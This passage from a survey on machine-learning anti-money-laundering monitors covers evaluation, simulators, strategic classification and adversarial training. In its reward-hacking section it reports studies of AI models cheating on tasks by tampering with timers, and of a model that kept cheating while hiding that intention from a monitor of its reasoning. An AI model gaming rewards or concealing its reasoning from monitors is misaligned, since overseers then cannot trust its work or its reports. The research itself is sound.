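In live use, analysts confirmed mules in 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The paper reports a 60% increase in detections "beyond existing review workflows", which seems to count something narrower. The rise in both the number of alerts and the share confirmed is good evidence that the model ranks customers better than the old rules did, because a bank can usually raise that share by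 flagging fewer accounts.

The evidence comes from one month at one bank with three analysts. They also read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

Much less is known about the accounts the model missed. The model's recall in the December test was 82%, but only among cases that someone had reviewed. Suppose the model scores 25,000 cases in a week and analysts confirm 89 mules among the 100 they check. The yield is 89% regardless of how many mules are among the other 24,900, but the true recall depends on that number. If 0.1% of them are mules, the model has missed about 25 and its true recall is 78%. If 1% are mules, it has missed 249 and its true recall is 26%.

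Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undetected mules contaminate the negative examples, and suggest that measuring yield on live alerts partly makes up for this. This measurement confirms that the alerts are good, but it can't reveal missed accounts. They also don't report how many mules the old rules would have caught but the model missed. Analysts' decisions feed back into the training data, so the feedback loop could develop here too. The police orders should slow it down, because they can identify mules the bank never suspected.

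### What simulators can and cannot show

A simulator avoids selective labels because the program records which payments it created as laundering. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, a virtual economy built at IBM. Companies pay wages and suppliers, people shop and save, and a few participants earn money from nine kinds of crime, including smuggling and extortion. The program tags criminal money at its source and follows it. If A pays B $100 of smuggling proceeds, B sends $50 of it to C, and C sends $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering. In one dataset of 176 million payments, 1 in 1,750 is laundering.

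SAML-D, the dataset on which Nahimana and Gaba tested their models, is built from patterns of behaviour. Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues, with a co-author from Danske Bank, introduced it in *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering*. According to *A Customer Level Fraudulent Activity Detection Benchmark* (2024), it has about 9.5 million payments that follow 11 normal and 17 suspicious patterns, and 0.104% of the payments are suspicious.

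For AMLGENTEX, Östman and colleagues first asked practitioners to rate the severity of seven problems in monitoring. Besides the rarity of laundering, the criminals' changes of method and their imitation of normal customers, these were:

- accounts belong to a worldwide network that has to be considered as a whole;
- privacy rules limit cooperation between banks;
- reliable labels are scarce;
- payment habits change over time.

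The simulator is designed to reproduce all seven. It first draws a network in which most accounts have few connections and a few have many. It then inserts normal and laundering patterns, some of which have the same shape. One account paying many others, for example, could be an employer or a launderer. Next it schedules the payments, with incomes based on Swedish statistics, and draws the amounts. In the released dataset, the mean is set to 637 kronor for normal payments and 799 for laundering payments. Users can also damage the labels on purpose by hiding some, flipping others or marking the contacts of launderers as suspicious.

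The designers had to decide how much the simulated laundering should differ from legitimate activity. They had no real cases to copy, so they adjusted the laundering settings until a simple decision tree reached a false-positive rate of 98%, a level reported for real rule-based systems. This makes the data suitably hard, but we can't use a model's score on it to judge how hard real laundering is to detect.

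Results depend heavily on the simulator. A common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. *AMLNet* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.90 for a detector on payments from its own simulator. The best model that Altman and colleagues tried on their medium-sized datasets scored 0.66 where criminals laundered often, and the same method scored 0.28 where they laundered less often. Altman and colleagues also warn that small changes to the simulator's settings can greatly change the amount of laundering it produces.

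A simulated launderer may be easier to recognise than a real one. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) concedes this possibility for its own results, since the same author created both the payments and the detector. *TransXion* (2026) finds that existing simulators rarely keep a customer's behaviour consistent with who the customer is. This makes it hard to study out-of-character payments, which are part of the legal test for a SAR. *TRACK* (2026) notes that simulated labels may lack the noise and delays of real ones. The simulated launderers in AMLGENTEX do not learn from being caught.

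*A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) describes SynthAML, a dataset that comes closer to real conditions. It imitates data from the Danish bank Spar Nord and contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions. The paper reports that performance on SynthAML carries over to the real world. But because the dataset is built around a bank's alerts, it probably also lacks examples of the laundering those alerts miss.

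Simulators are more useful for questions that require knowing which payments are really criminal, such as how much missing labels harm detection. Östman and colleagues found that detection got worse as they hid more of the labels, especially for two of the methods that use the payment network. In *KONTOGRAPH*'s simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard schemes, neither of which a real bank could calculate.

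### Measuring success when laundering is rare

Some popular measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, make a monitor look better than it is. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of honest payments flagged. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random laundering payment above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Nahimana and Gaba's best single model reached 0.79 on SAML-D, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision at each level of recall, was 0.047. Guessing would give about 0.001, so the model is much better than chance, but most of its alerts would be wrong at any useful level of recall.

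The two measures differ because there are so many honest payments. Flagging 1% of them hardly changes the ROC curve, but in this test it would produce over 14,000 false alerts. The precision-recall curve is therefore better for rare events.

Neither curve takes account of how many alerts a bank's staff can review. Recall within a fixed budget does, because it measures the share of all laundering payments that appear among the highest-scoring payments, counting only as many as investigators have time to review. Nahimana and Gaba's test period contained about 1,700 laundering payments. A simple set of rules flagged some 152,000 payments and caught 525 of them. The top 5% of the model's ranking, about 71,000 payments, contained roughly 580, so the model would have found more laundering than the rules with less than half the reviews. At 90% precision the model caught only 64, and a comparison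 using that figure makes the rules look better at finding laundering.

A single budget can be misleading if staffing changes, so Goldar and colleagues average over three. If *R*(*b*) is recall when investigators review the top *b* of claims, their measure is

0.25 × *R*(2%) + 0.5 × *R*(4%) + 0.25 × *R*(6%).

This is how they arrived at the 53% and 65% above. Even with the better model, investigators would read mostly legitimate claims. In the last test period, they would have had to read the top 4%, about 6,900 claims, to find roughly 19 of the 29 that Fremtind reported for laundering.

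With so few positive cases, a small difference between models may be luck. Each of the insurer's test periods contained 29 laundering claims, so catching one more raises recall by over three percentage points. The improvement from 53% to 65% is between three and four extra claims per period. The wider labels did better than laundering labels alone in all four periods, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the margin ranged from about 1 point to 26.

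## Predicting how launderers will respond

The measures in the previous section are based on past payments. But once a bank starts using a model, customers with something to hide may change how they pay, and the model then has to score payments unlike those in its test data. Unlike ordinary data drift, such as a general move from cash to cards, evasion depends on what the model looks for. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for tracking drift don't solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

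Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumed that one side publishes its rule and the other adjusts to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied how deploying a model shifts the data as a whole, without modeling the opponent's reasoning. None of these papers is about laundering, but all three models can be restated with a bank on one side and launderers on the other.

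| Model | Order of moves | What each side knows | What limits evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification (Dalvi and colleagues) | The bank trains a model, the launderer disguises payments, the bank adjusts to the disguise | Each side knows the other's costs, and the launderer knows the model | The cost of each change, set against the gain from escaping |
| Strategic classification (Hardt and colleagues) | The bank commits to a rule, then the launderer responds | The launderer knows the rule, and the bank knows what evasion costs | The cost of moving to a safe position, set against the same gain |
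| Performative prediction (Perdomo and colleagues) | The bank deploys a model, payments shift, the bank retrains, and so on | The bank sees the new payments but need not know why they changed | How strongly payments respond to a change in the model |

### A filter that expects disguise

Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on spam, starting with naive Bayes, a common type of filter that learns how strongly each word points to spam or to honest mail and adds up the evidence. Their simulated spammer lost 1 unit for each harmless word it added to a message and gained 20 units if the message got through. It added the fewest words that would beat the filter, and left the message alone if it would need more than 20.

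The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for disguise. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and stopped none of the 2,412 honest ones, while the original had stopped two. The recovery was less complete when the spammer could swap words for synonyms. The original filter then missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

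The new filter works because anyone who knows how hard each disguise is for a spammer can predict the easiest one. A bank knows much less about how hard each disguise is for a launderer. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) doesn't assume this knowledge and instead has the classifier learn from how people respond over many rounds. But a bank would have to see launderers' responses to do this, and it doesn't see the ones that evade detection.

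Launderers also know less than the simulated spammer. They can't inspect the model. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, so a launderer whose account stays open may already be the subject of one.

### The price of catching everyone

In Hardt and colleagues' model, people change their behaviour only if they gain more from a better result than they lose by changing. If that loss depends on a single score, the best rule is a threshold on that score, shifted to allow for how far people will change their behaviour to meet it.

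Suppose a bank gives each customer a risk score in whole points and wants to catch every launderer whose true score, before any attempt to hide, is 60 or more. Lowering the score by one point takes 1 unit of fees, delay or effort, and a launderer will accept up to 5 units to avoid an alert. All 100 launderers have true scores of at least 60, and 40 of them have true scores between 60 and 64. Among honest customers, 200 score 60 or more and 300 score between 55 and 59. Honest customers do nothing to change their scores.

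| Threshold | Do launderers hide? | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 60 | Yes | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| 55 | No, as it costs too much | 100 | 500 | 17% |

With the threshold at 60, the 40 launderers who score between 60 and 64 can each lower their scores to 59 with 5 units or less. To catch them all, the bank has to lower the threshold to 55. A launderer with a true score of 60 would then have to reach 54, which takes 6 units. The bank catches 40 more launderers but also flags 300 more honest customers.

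The bank could raise the cost of evasion instead. If each point cost 2 units, a launderer could afford only two, and a threshold of 58 would be low enough. Harsher penalties could have the opposite effect, because a launderer who faces a longer sentence has reason to pay more to avoid detection. If the launderer's budget rose to 8 units and each point cost 1 unit, the threshold would have to fall to 52, unless the penalty deterred the launderer altogether.

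The 300 extra false positives arise because honest customers don't adapt, whereas everyone does in Hardt and colleagues' model. Their example is a school that favours pupils from homes with many books, so parents buy books they will never read. If the 300 honest customers also spent up to 5 units each, they could all get their scores down to 54, and the lower threshold would flag only customers with true scores of 60 or more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines the burden that adapting puts on honest people, and notes that some groups can game a rule more easily than others. A bank's honest customers don't know their scores, so their burden is being investigated.

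In practice, changing the size of a payment, changing banks and changing countries take different amounts of effort and money, and what is easy for a restaurant may be hard for a private customer. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption behind the shifted threshold "strong and somewhat unrealistic". Without that assumption, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for rules that are only locally optimal.

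These proofs concern the worst case, so a rough estimate of costs can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

### Why retraining may not settle

Banks usually deal with changed behaviour by retraining on newer data. In the example above, this could undo the bank's best decision, which was to set the threshold at 55. At that threshold, launderers gain nothing by hiding, so all of them show their true scores. The alerts between 55 and 59 then contain 300 honest customers and no launderers. Given those results, a manager would sensibly move the threshold back to 60, and 40 launderers would escape again.

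Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and optimal if no other model would do better once people have responded. The threshold of 55 may be optimal for a bank that cares enough about missed laundering, but it isn't stable.

Repeated retraining can settle on a stable model if launderers respond weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and a similar calculation works for evasion. Suppose that 80% of accounts with sudden bursts of payments are laundering, compared with 20% of other accounts. (Real shares would be far lower.) A model trained on these data assigns the two groups probabilities of 80% and 20%, each 30 points from 50%. Launderers respond by avoiding bursts, which moves the true shares from their original values toward 50% by half the model's gap, or 15 points, to 65% and 35%. The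 bank retrains on these figures, launderers avoid bursts less, and the shares move to 72.5% and 27.5%. After more rounds they settle at 70% and 30%.

The settled model is stable but not quite optimal. Its average squared error is 0.210. A model that assigned 65% and 35% would have an error of 0.205, because launderers have less reason to avoid bursts when the model relies on them less. The original model has an error of 0.25 once launderers respond, no better than assigning 50% to every account.

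If launderers responded twice as strongly, bursts would become useless as a sign of laundering under the first model. The bank would stop looking for bursts, launderers would go back to using them, and the bank would start looking for them again. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar cycle when they ran their spam game for many rounds. Spammers used certain harmless words until the filter began treating them as signs of spam, then avoided those words until the filter treated them as harmless again.

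Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, *γ* measures how sharply the model's error curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change. If *ε* is larger, retraining may never converge. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions to several competing models and to people who influence each other, but these extensions also need limits on how the data respond to the models.

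The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but a launderer who has learned a new method won't forget it when the bank returns to an old model. Timing also favours the launderer. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models the interaction between banks, launderers and a regulator. In it, launderers see which accounts the authorities act against and adapt for the next round, while the true labels arrive late.

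### Evidence from payments

The clearest evidence that launderers adapt comes from a publicly known threshold. The United States introduced its $10,000 cash-reporting rule in 1970. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting their cash to stay below it, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*).

Jensen and colleagues tested whether launderers also split transactions to stay below a threshold when the bank keeps it secret. They used 2019 data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where one of them works. The data covered two types of transaction, with about 50,000 and 250,000 observations. If launderers knew a threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just below it and fewer above. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to transactions further from the threshold, used it to estimate the number expected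 near the threshold, and compared this with the actual number. They found no sign of splitting.

Jensen and colleagues also had a natural experiment, because the bank withdrew one of the thresholds in 2020 or 2021. They compared transaction sizes in the month before the change with those in the same month a year later and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). Sizes did differ over periods longer than two months, which they attribute to the Covid-19 lockdown.

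These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. In simulations, the first test reliably found splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions. When it affected 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller dataset and found it in the larger one under two of three settings. Laundering of every kind makes up about 0.1% of payments in the simulated datasets from the previous section. The second test could also miss a leak if launderers knew the threshold but never learned that the bank had withdrawn it.

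Still, the contrast with the public $10,000 rule suggests that secrecy helps. Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on it, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. Jensen and colleagues mention cases of bank employees helping criminals launder money.

How carefully launderers calculate is disputed, and Jensen and colleagues list an economic model of the launderer by McCarthy, van Santen and Fiedler (2015) as one contribution to the debate. They write that a fully rational launderer would weigh the expected punishment against the cost of handling many small transactions. Knowing the threshold would let the launderer avoid detection with as few transactions as possible.

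### Moving to another bank or channel

Displacement is harder to measure than splitting because a bank can't see where its former customers went. If suspicious payments fall after a bank tightens its rules, there may be less laundering, better-hidden laundering or the same laundering somewhere else.

*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (Zheng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that sophisticated launderers split their activity between institutions so that it looks ordinary to each one. In tests on 1.4 million transactions across seven markets, sharing signals between markets raised precision in finding high-risk networks by 60%. This supports the idea that one institution sees too little, but it doesn't show that launderers moved because a rule had tightened. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) reports that criminals often prefer decentralised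 cryptocurrency services to centralised ones with anti-laundering controls. Displacement would produce this preference, but so could other factors, such as speed.

Sanctions provide better-documented cases. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describes how North Korea changed the way it earned money abroad. In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. After the pandemic closed its borders, North Korea deployed thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. Iran turned to cryptocurrency in 2018 to evade US sanctions. Both are states with strong reasons to adapt, and the pandemic makes it hard to say how much of North Korea's change was due to the UN order.

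### What AI has changed so far

Arnold's paper, published in May 2026, describes both current uses of AI and expected ones. In the observed cases, people mostly use AI to fake identities. North Korean IT workers have used it to write CVs, create online personas, and disguise their faces during live video interviews. According to a FinCEN alert that Arnold cites, banks reported more suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024, often altered or invented identity documents. In early 2024, criminals used a fake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them nearly $27 million.

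Arnold's more alarming examples are forecasts. AI could probe banks' systems to map their thresholds, and autonomous agents could run networks of shell companies and keep moving money after the police arrest the people in charge. The paper's summary says sanctions evaders "are beginning" to use AI for such probing, but the chapter on the subject describes it as a next-generation threat and gives no observed case. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *Beware the Robots* (2025), Arnold criticises the Financial Action Task Force for finding the evidence on AI-enabled evasion "too nascent to draw conclusions". Judging by the cases Arnold presents, that finding was fair for probing but not for false identities. Arnold finished the research in November 2025, so the paper doesn't show how common probing has become since then.

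In the observed cases, people defeat identity checks. None of these cases shows a launderer using AI to arrange payments so that a bank's monitor misses them. They still matter for monitoring because an evader who can create identities cheaply can more easily replace a closed account. Arnold expects AI mainly to make existing methods faster and cheaper. In the worked example, if each point cost half a unit instead of one, a launderer could lower the score by 10 points, and the bank would need a threshold of 50 to catch everyone.

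### Which launderers take part in the arms race

Dalvi and colleagues call the contest between spammers and filters never-ending. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton also start from a classifier that degrades as its adversary adapts, and ask whether the two sides can reach an equilibrium. This "arms race" description fits spam well because a spammer can send millions of messages and quickly learn which ones get through, but it fits only some launderers.

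States and professional launderers are the most likely to adapt, since they move money repeatedly and can apply what they learn to many transactions. Others may not adapt at all. Jensen and colleagues note that some people move criminal money without knowing it. The Singapore bank's mule detector still caught most known mules eight weeks after its training data ended, so many had evidently not learned to avoid it.

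Some people copy methods that worked for others. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that the harm to a classifier is smaller when people imitate each other than when everyone works out the best response. That result comes from a general model, though, and in laundering one professional's discovery might spread quickly among clients.

A bank that assumes every launderer adapts will flag too many honest customers. If only 10 of the 40 launderers in the worked example hide, lowering the threshold to 55 catches 10 more launderers instead of 40, but still flags 300 more honest customers. The bank then flags 30 more honest customers for each extra launderer it catches, compared with 7.5 if all 40 hide.

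Monitoring can also partly succeed when launderers evade it. A launderer who spends money to escape an alert has less to enjoy or invest, and if evasion costs more than laundering is worth, the launderer will stop. Neither effect appears in the bank's count of alerts. *A Microeconomic Foundation for Optimal Money Laundering Policies* (2019) estimates that Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain should each spend about 35% of the relevant enforcement budget on laundering controls. The estimate comes from an economic model that uses criminal proceeds, fines and the wages people could earn elsewhere.

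Higher laundering costs reduce crime only if criminals need to launder. Haak's *To Launder or Not to Launder* (2025) models a criminal who can also spend dirty money directly. The criminologist Michael Levi adds that tighter controls may make it easier for criminals to get illicit finance, presumably because others who can't launder their cash are willing to lend it.

A launderer may find it easy to move to a less careful bank. The first bank's losses and alerts would then both fall, and its managers could reasonably think that their monitor was working, while total laundering stayed the same.

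## Training the monitor against simulated launderers

A bank can look for a monitor's weaknesses before real launderers expose them by building a simulated launderer, letting it search for payments that pass, and training the monitor on those payments. This is called adversarial training, which means training a model on real or simulated attacks designed to defeat it. Strategic classification derives the launderer's best response from assumed costs, whereas adversarial training finds a good response by searching.

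### The training loop

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, set out the aim for a network of payments. Let *G* be the recorded payments, *θ* the monitor's internal settings and *L* the monitor's error. The launderer may replace *G* with any version *G*′ that differs from it in at most Δ payments, and *B*(*G*, Δ) is the set of all such versions. The bank then looks for

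min over *θ* of [ max over *G*′ in *B*(*G*, Δ) of *L*(*θ*, *G*′) ].

The inner maximum is the launderer's problem, which is to find the permitted changes that cause the most errors. The outer minimum is the bank's, which is to find the settings for which even those changes do little harm. No formula gives the inner maximum, so the two sides approximate the solution in turns:

1. The bank trains a monitor on recorded payments and freezes it.
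2. The simulated launderer tries changes within its budget and keeps those that lower the monitor's scores most.
3. The bank labels the changed payments as laundering and retrains the monitor on them, together with honest payments.
4. The launderer searches again, this time against the new monitor, and the cycle repeats until further rounds bring little improvement or the computing budget runs out.

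Suppose a launderer sends $50,000 through one account to five others within an hour, and the monitor scores the account at 0.90 against a threshold of 0.80. Spreading the payments over a day lowers the score to 0.84. Adding two intermediate accounts lowers it to 0.77, so the money passes. The bank then trains the monitor on this version, and the retrained monitor scores it at 0.88. The launderer now has to try something else, perhaps smaller amounts.

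The monitor learns to resist only the kinds of change that the designers put into *B*. If the simulated launderer can't open a company, the training doesn't protect against real launderers who open one.

### From scripted criminals to learned ones

At J.P. Morgan, Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020) built an early laundering simulation, described in *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces*. They gave each simulated customer goals, such as buying a house or laundering the proceeds of a crime, and used a planning program to work out the steps. The criminals also pursued ordinary goals, which made them harder to tell apart from other customers. The classifier compared each new customer's history with 20 stored ones, half of them criminal, and assigned the label of the closest match.

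The classifier labelled all 20 test customers correctly in most settings, partly because of a flaw in the simulation. The designers had tried to make criminals and other customers alike, but only the criminals set up companies, withdrew cash or used digital currency. When Borrajo and colleagues hid these actions, accuracy fell to 65% with the simplest way of comparing histories but stayed at 100% with the most elaborate. They also trained the classifier on criminals who deposited cash and tested it on criminals who used digital currency. It made no mistakes, but it needed 8.3 observations on average instead of 2.75. Digital currency was one of the actions that had distinguished the criminals, so this is weak evidence that the classifier could recognise new methods in general.

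The 2020 launderers chose their methods at random from fixed probabilities and, like those in the AMLGENTEX simulator of Östman and colleagues, didn't learn from the detector. The launderer in *TransXion* learns from it through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. It edits known laundering patterns by inserting intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and changing amounts or times, and it earns a reward when a monitor's performance drops.

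When the agent edited the laundering in the AMLworld data, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.64 to 0.51 for a model that uses the payment network, and from 0.38 to 0.33 for one based on decision trees. An agent that had practised only against a tree-based monitor lowered the network model's score even further, to 0.43. A launderer may therefore be able to practise on a substitute without seeing the bank's own model. The agent worked against a monitor trained beforehand, so *TransXion* shows how a launderer can adapt but doesn't test retraining the monitor in response.

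Heijmans and colleagues ran both halves on AMLworld. Their monitor was a graph neural network, which scores each payment partly by the payments around it. The simulated launderer knew everything about the monitor but could change only which criminal account received a laundering payment. When it rerouted half of these payments, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by up to a fifth. Rerouting 5% or less reduced the area by under 5%, and random rerouting did much less damage than a planned attack.

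The researchers then retrained the monitor against attacks that rerouted 20% of the laundering payments. Even when the launderer rerouted half of the payments, the retrained monitor's performance fell only about as much as the original's had under random rerouting. Its performance on unaltered payments changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The test was fair because the launderer searched for new attacks against the retrained monitor, but it could still make only one kind of change.

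The best evidence from live payments concerns fraud. He, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with the payment company Ant International on *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method infers from real payment sequences what fraudsters tend to prefer, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. It then generates new sequences that reflect similar preferences and adds them to the training data. In a 30-day trial, the share of all fraud found in the 2% of payments with the highest scores rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another.

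The practical gain was small. The company found 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 a payment. Much of the improvement may have come simply from showing the detector fraud more often during training. In offline tests on the company's main detector, the generated sequences raised recall by 1.6 points, but repeating real fraud examples raised it by 1.1. On another detector, every method of adding examples, including this one, lowered recall. The simulated fraudsters imitated observed fraud and did not search for ways to beat the detector, so the trial provides little evidence about protection against new tactics.

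### What the monitor is rewarded for

Adversarial training makes a monitor better at earning its reward. Whether this reduces laundering depends on the reward, as an invented game shows. Each period, a launderer can move 10 units of money through channel A or 6 through channel B. The monitor can watch one channel and stops whatever the launderer sends through it. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

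| Money that gets through | Launderer uses A | Launderer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor watches A | 0 | 6 |
| Monitor watches B | 10 | 0 |

If the monitor always watches A, the launderer uses B and gets 6 through. If it always watches B, the launderer uses A and gets 10 through. The monitor does better by varying its choice unpredictably. Let *q* be the share of periods in which it watches A. On average, the launderer gets 10(1 − *q*) through by using A and 6*q* by using B. These are equal when *q* = 0.625, and an average of 3.75 then gets through whichever channel the launderer uses. With any other *q*, the launderer can average more than 3.75 by choosing the better channel.

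Suppose the monitor's reward is the value it stops. If it trains only on a launderer who has always used A, it will learn to always watch A and will let 6 through once the launderer moves. If the launderer keeps adapting, the only stable outcome is that the monitor watches A 62.5% of the time and the launderer uses A 37.5% of the time. Adversarial pressure therefore cuts the loss from 6 to 3.75.

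If we add channel C, where two petty offenders together move 0.5 every period, watching C always produces two catches, while watching A or B produces at most one. A monitor rewarded for the number of catches will always watch C, and the launderer will send 10 through A every period. Training against a cleverer simulated launderer would not change this, because the launderer cannot reduce the monitor's two catches. A monitor rewarded for the value of its catches would ignore C and let through 4.25 in total, including the petty offenders' 0.5.

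Without channel C, the two rewards work equally well. A monitor rewarded for each catch would still settle on watching A 62.5% of the time, and 3.75 would still get through. A bank that tested its monitor only on serious laundering would therefore not discover the problem with counting catches.

A mixed reward can fail suddenly. Suppose the monitor earns the value it stops plus a bonus for each catch, and both sides adapt until neither gains by changing:

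| Bonus for each catch | What the monitor watches | Launderer's money that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2.2 | A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% | 3.75 |
| About 2.2 to 9.5 | A 40% of the time, C 60% | 6 |
| Above 9.5 | C all the time | 10 |

A small bonus does no harm, but when it passes 2.2, the monitor stops watching B altogether and the loss jumps from 3.75 to 6.

Real systems can use a reward that better reflects their value. Zheng and colleagues trained a system to decide when to keep watching an account and when to freeze it, weighing the losses prevented against costs and inconvenience to customers. It prevented 79% of potential losses, compared with 49% under fixed rules. A bank can make this calculation only with data that show which payments were criminal, and live monitoring rarely provides such data.

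### When a reward stops tracking the goal

The monitor that always watches C is an example of reward hacking because it earns more reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define a proxy reward as unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. They prove that if a system can choose any random mixture of actions, two rewards that rank its behaviour differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy can therefore fail in principle, although the theorem doesn't establish how likely or serious the failure is.

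Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such failures in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model's scores as the true goal, trained other models to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed

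*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's behaviour, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, for instance, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero when *d* = 10. Larger imitation models and more training data delayed the decline.

Each round of adversarial training optimises the monitor further for the same reward. If that reward is SAR yield, more rounds could eventually make the monitor worse at finding laundering, even as its yield improves. The exact curve probably doesn't carry over, since it comes from language models and an artificial true goal. A bank would also struggle to find the peak, because it can't measure the true score.

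By 2025, researchers were finding reward hacking in leading AI models. METR, which tests such models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the timing instead. It cheated in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks.

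In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down.

A payment-scoring model can only learn patterns in the data that earn reward, such as the kinds of alert that reviewers readily accept; it can't tamper with a timer. The result on hidden intentions is closer to laundering because it shows what happens when a system is rewarded partly on the output of the detector monitoring it. Designers train a simulated launderer in the same way, and concealment is useful there, though it would be harmful in an AI system that the bank relied on.

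The simulated launderer can exploit its reward too. In *TransXion*, the agent is rewarded for lowering the monitor's performance and penalized for invalid edits, but the reward doesn't account for fees, delay or the risk that an intermediary steals the money. Although a budget limits the edits, the agent may still learn disguises that no real launderer would use. A monitor trained against it could then focus on the wrong patterns.

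### Four ways to fail with the right reward

A monitor with a good reward can still learn the wrong things if the simulated launderers are unlike real ones. The launderer in Heijmans and colleagues' experiments had a complete copy of the monitor but could not change the size or timing of a payment. Real launderers are in nearly the opposite position. The launderer in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* sees only frozen accounts and takes the lowest risk score among them as an estimate of the threshold. This launderer can split payments, change their timing, use other intermediaries or open new accounts, each at a cost.

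The simulated opponent's goal also affects how useful the training is. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained detectors of state-run propaganda accounts against simulated accounts. Some of these accounts were rewarded for reaching an audience, some for avoiding detection and some for both. Those rewarded only for reaching an audience became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that the detector already recognised. A simulated launderer rewarded only for moving money quickly might be equally unhelpful for training a monitor.

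An opponent that has to balance gain against concealment is more realistic. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025) trains detectors to catch video-game players who use software to see hidden information. To avoid detection, the simulated cheaters had to delay collecting items or bet less. At the same level of detectability, they earned less against a detector trained with them than against a fixed one. If the same happened in payments, adversarial training would make laundering more expensive even when it didn't stop the laundering.

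The two sides can also keep repeating the same strategies, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammers and filter did. Suppose the monitor in the channel game always watches the channel that the launderer used last, and the launderer knows this. When the monitor watches A, the launderer uses B and gets 6 through. When the monitor switches to B, the launderer returns to A and gets 10 through. The average loss is 8, more than twice the 3.75 that a monitor could guarantee by choosing channels at random in the right proportions. More rounds of training don't help, because each new monitor is trained only against the latest launderer.

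A monitor trained only on the newest attacks may also lose its ability to recognise older ones, and launderers can return to a method that worked five years ago. Tian and Rizoiu guard against both problems by keeping every earlier version of the detector and every batch of the agent's attacks. In some rounds, each side trains against a random draw from this history instead of its current opponent.

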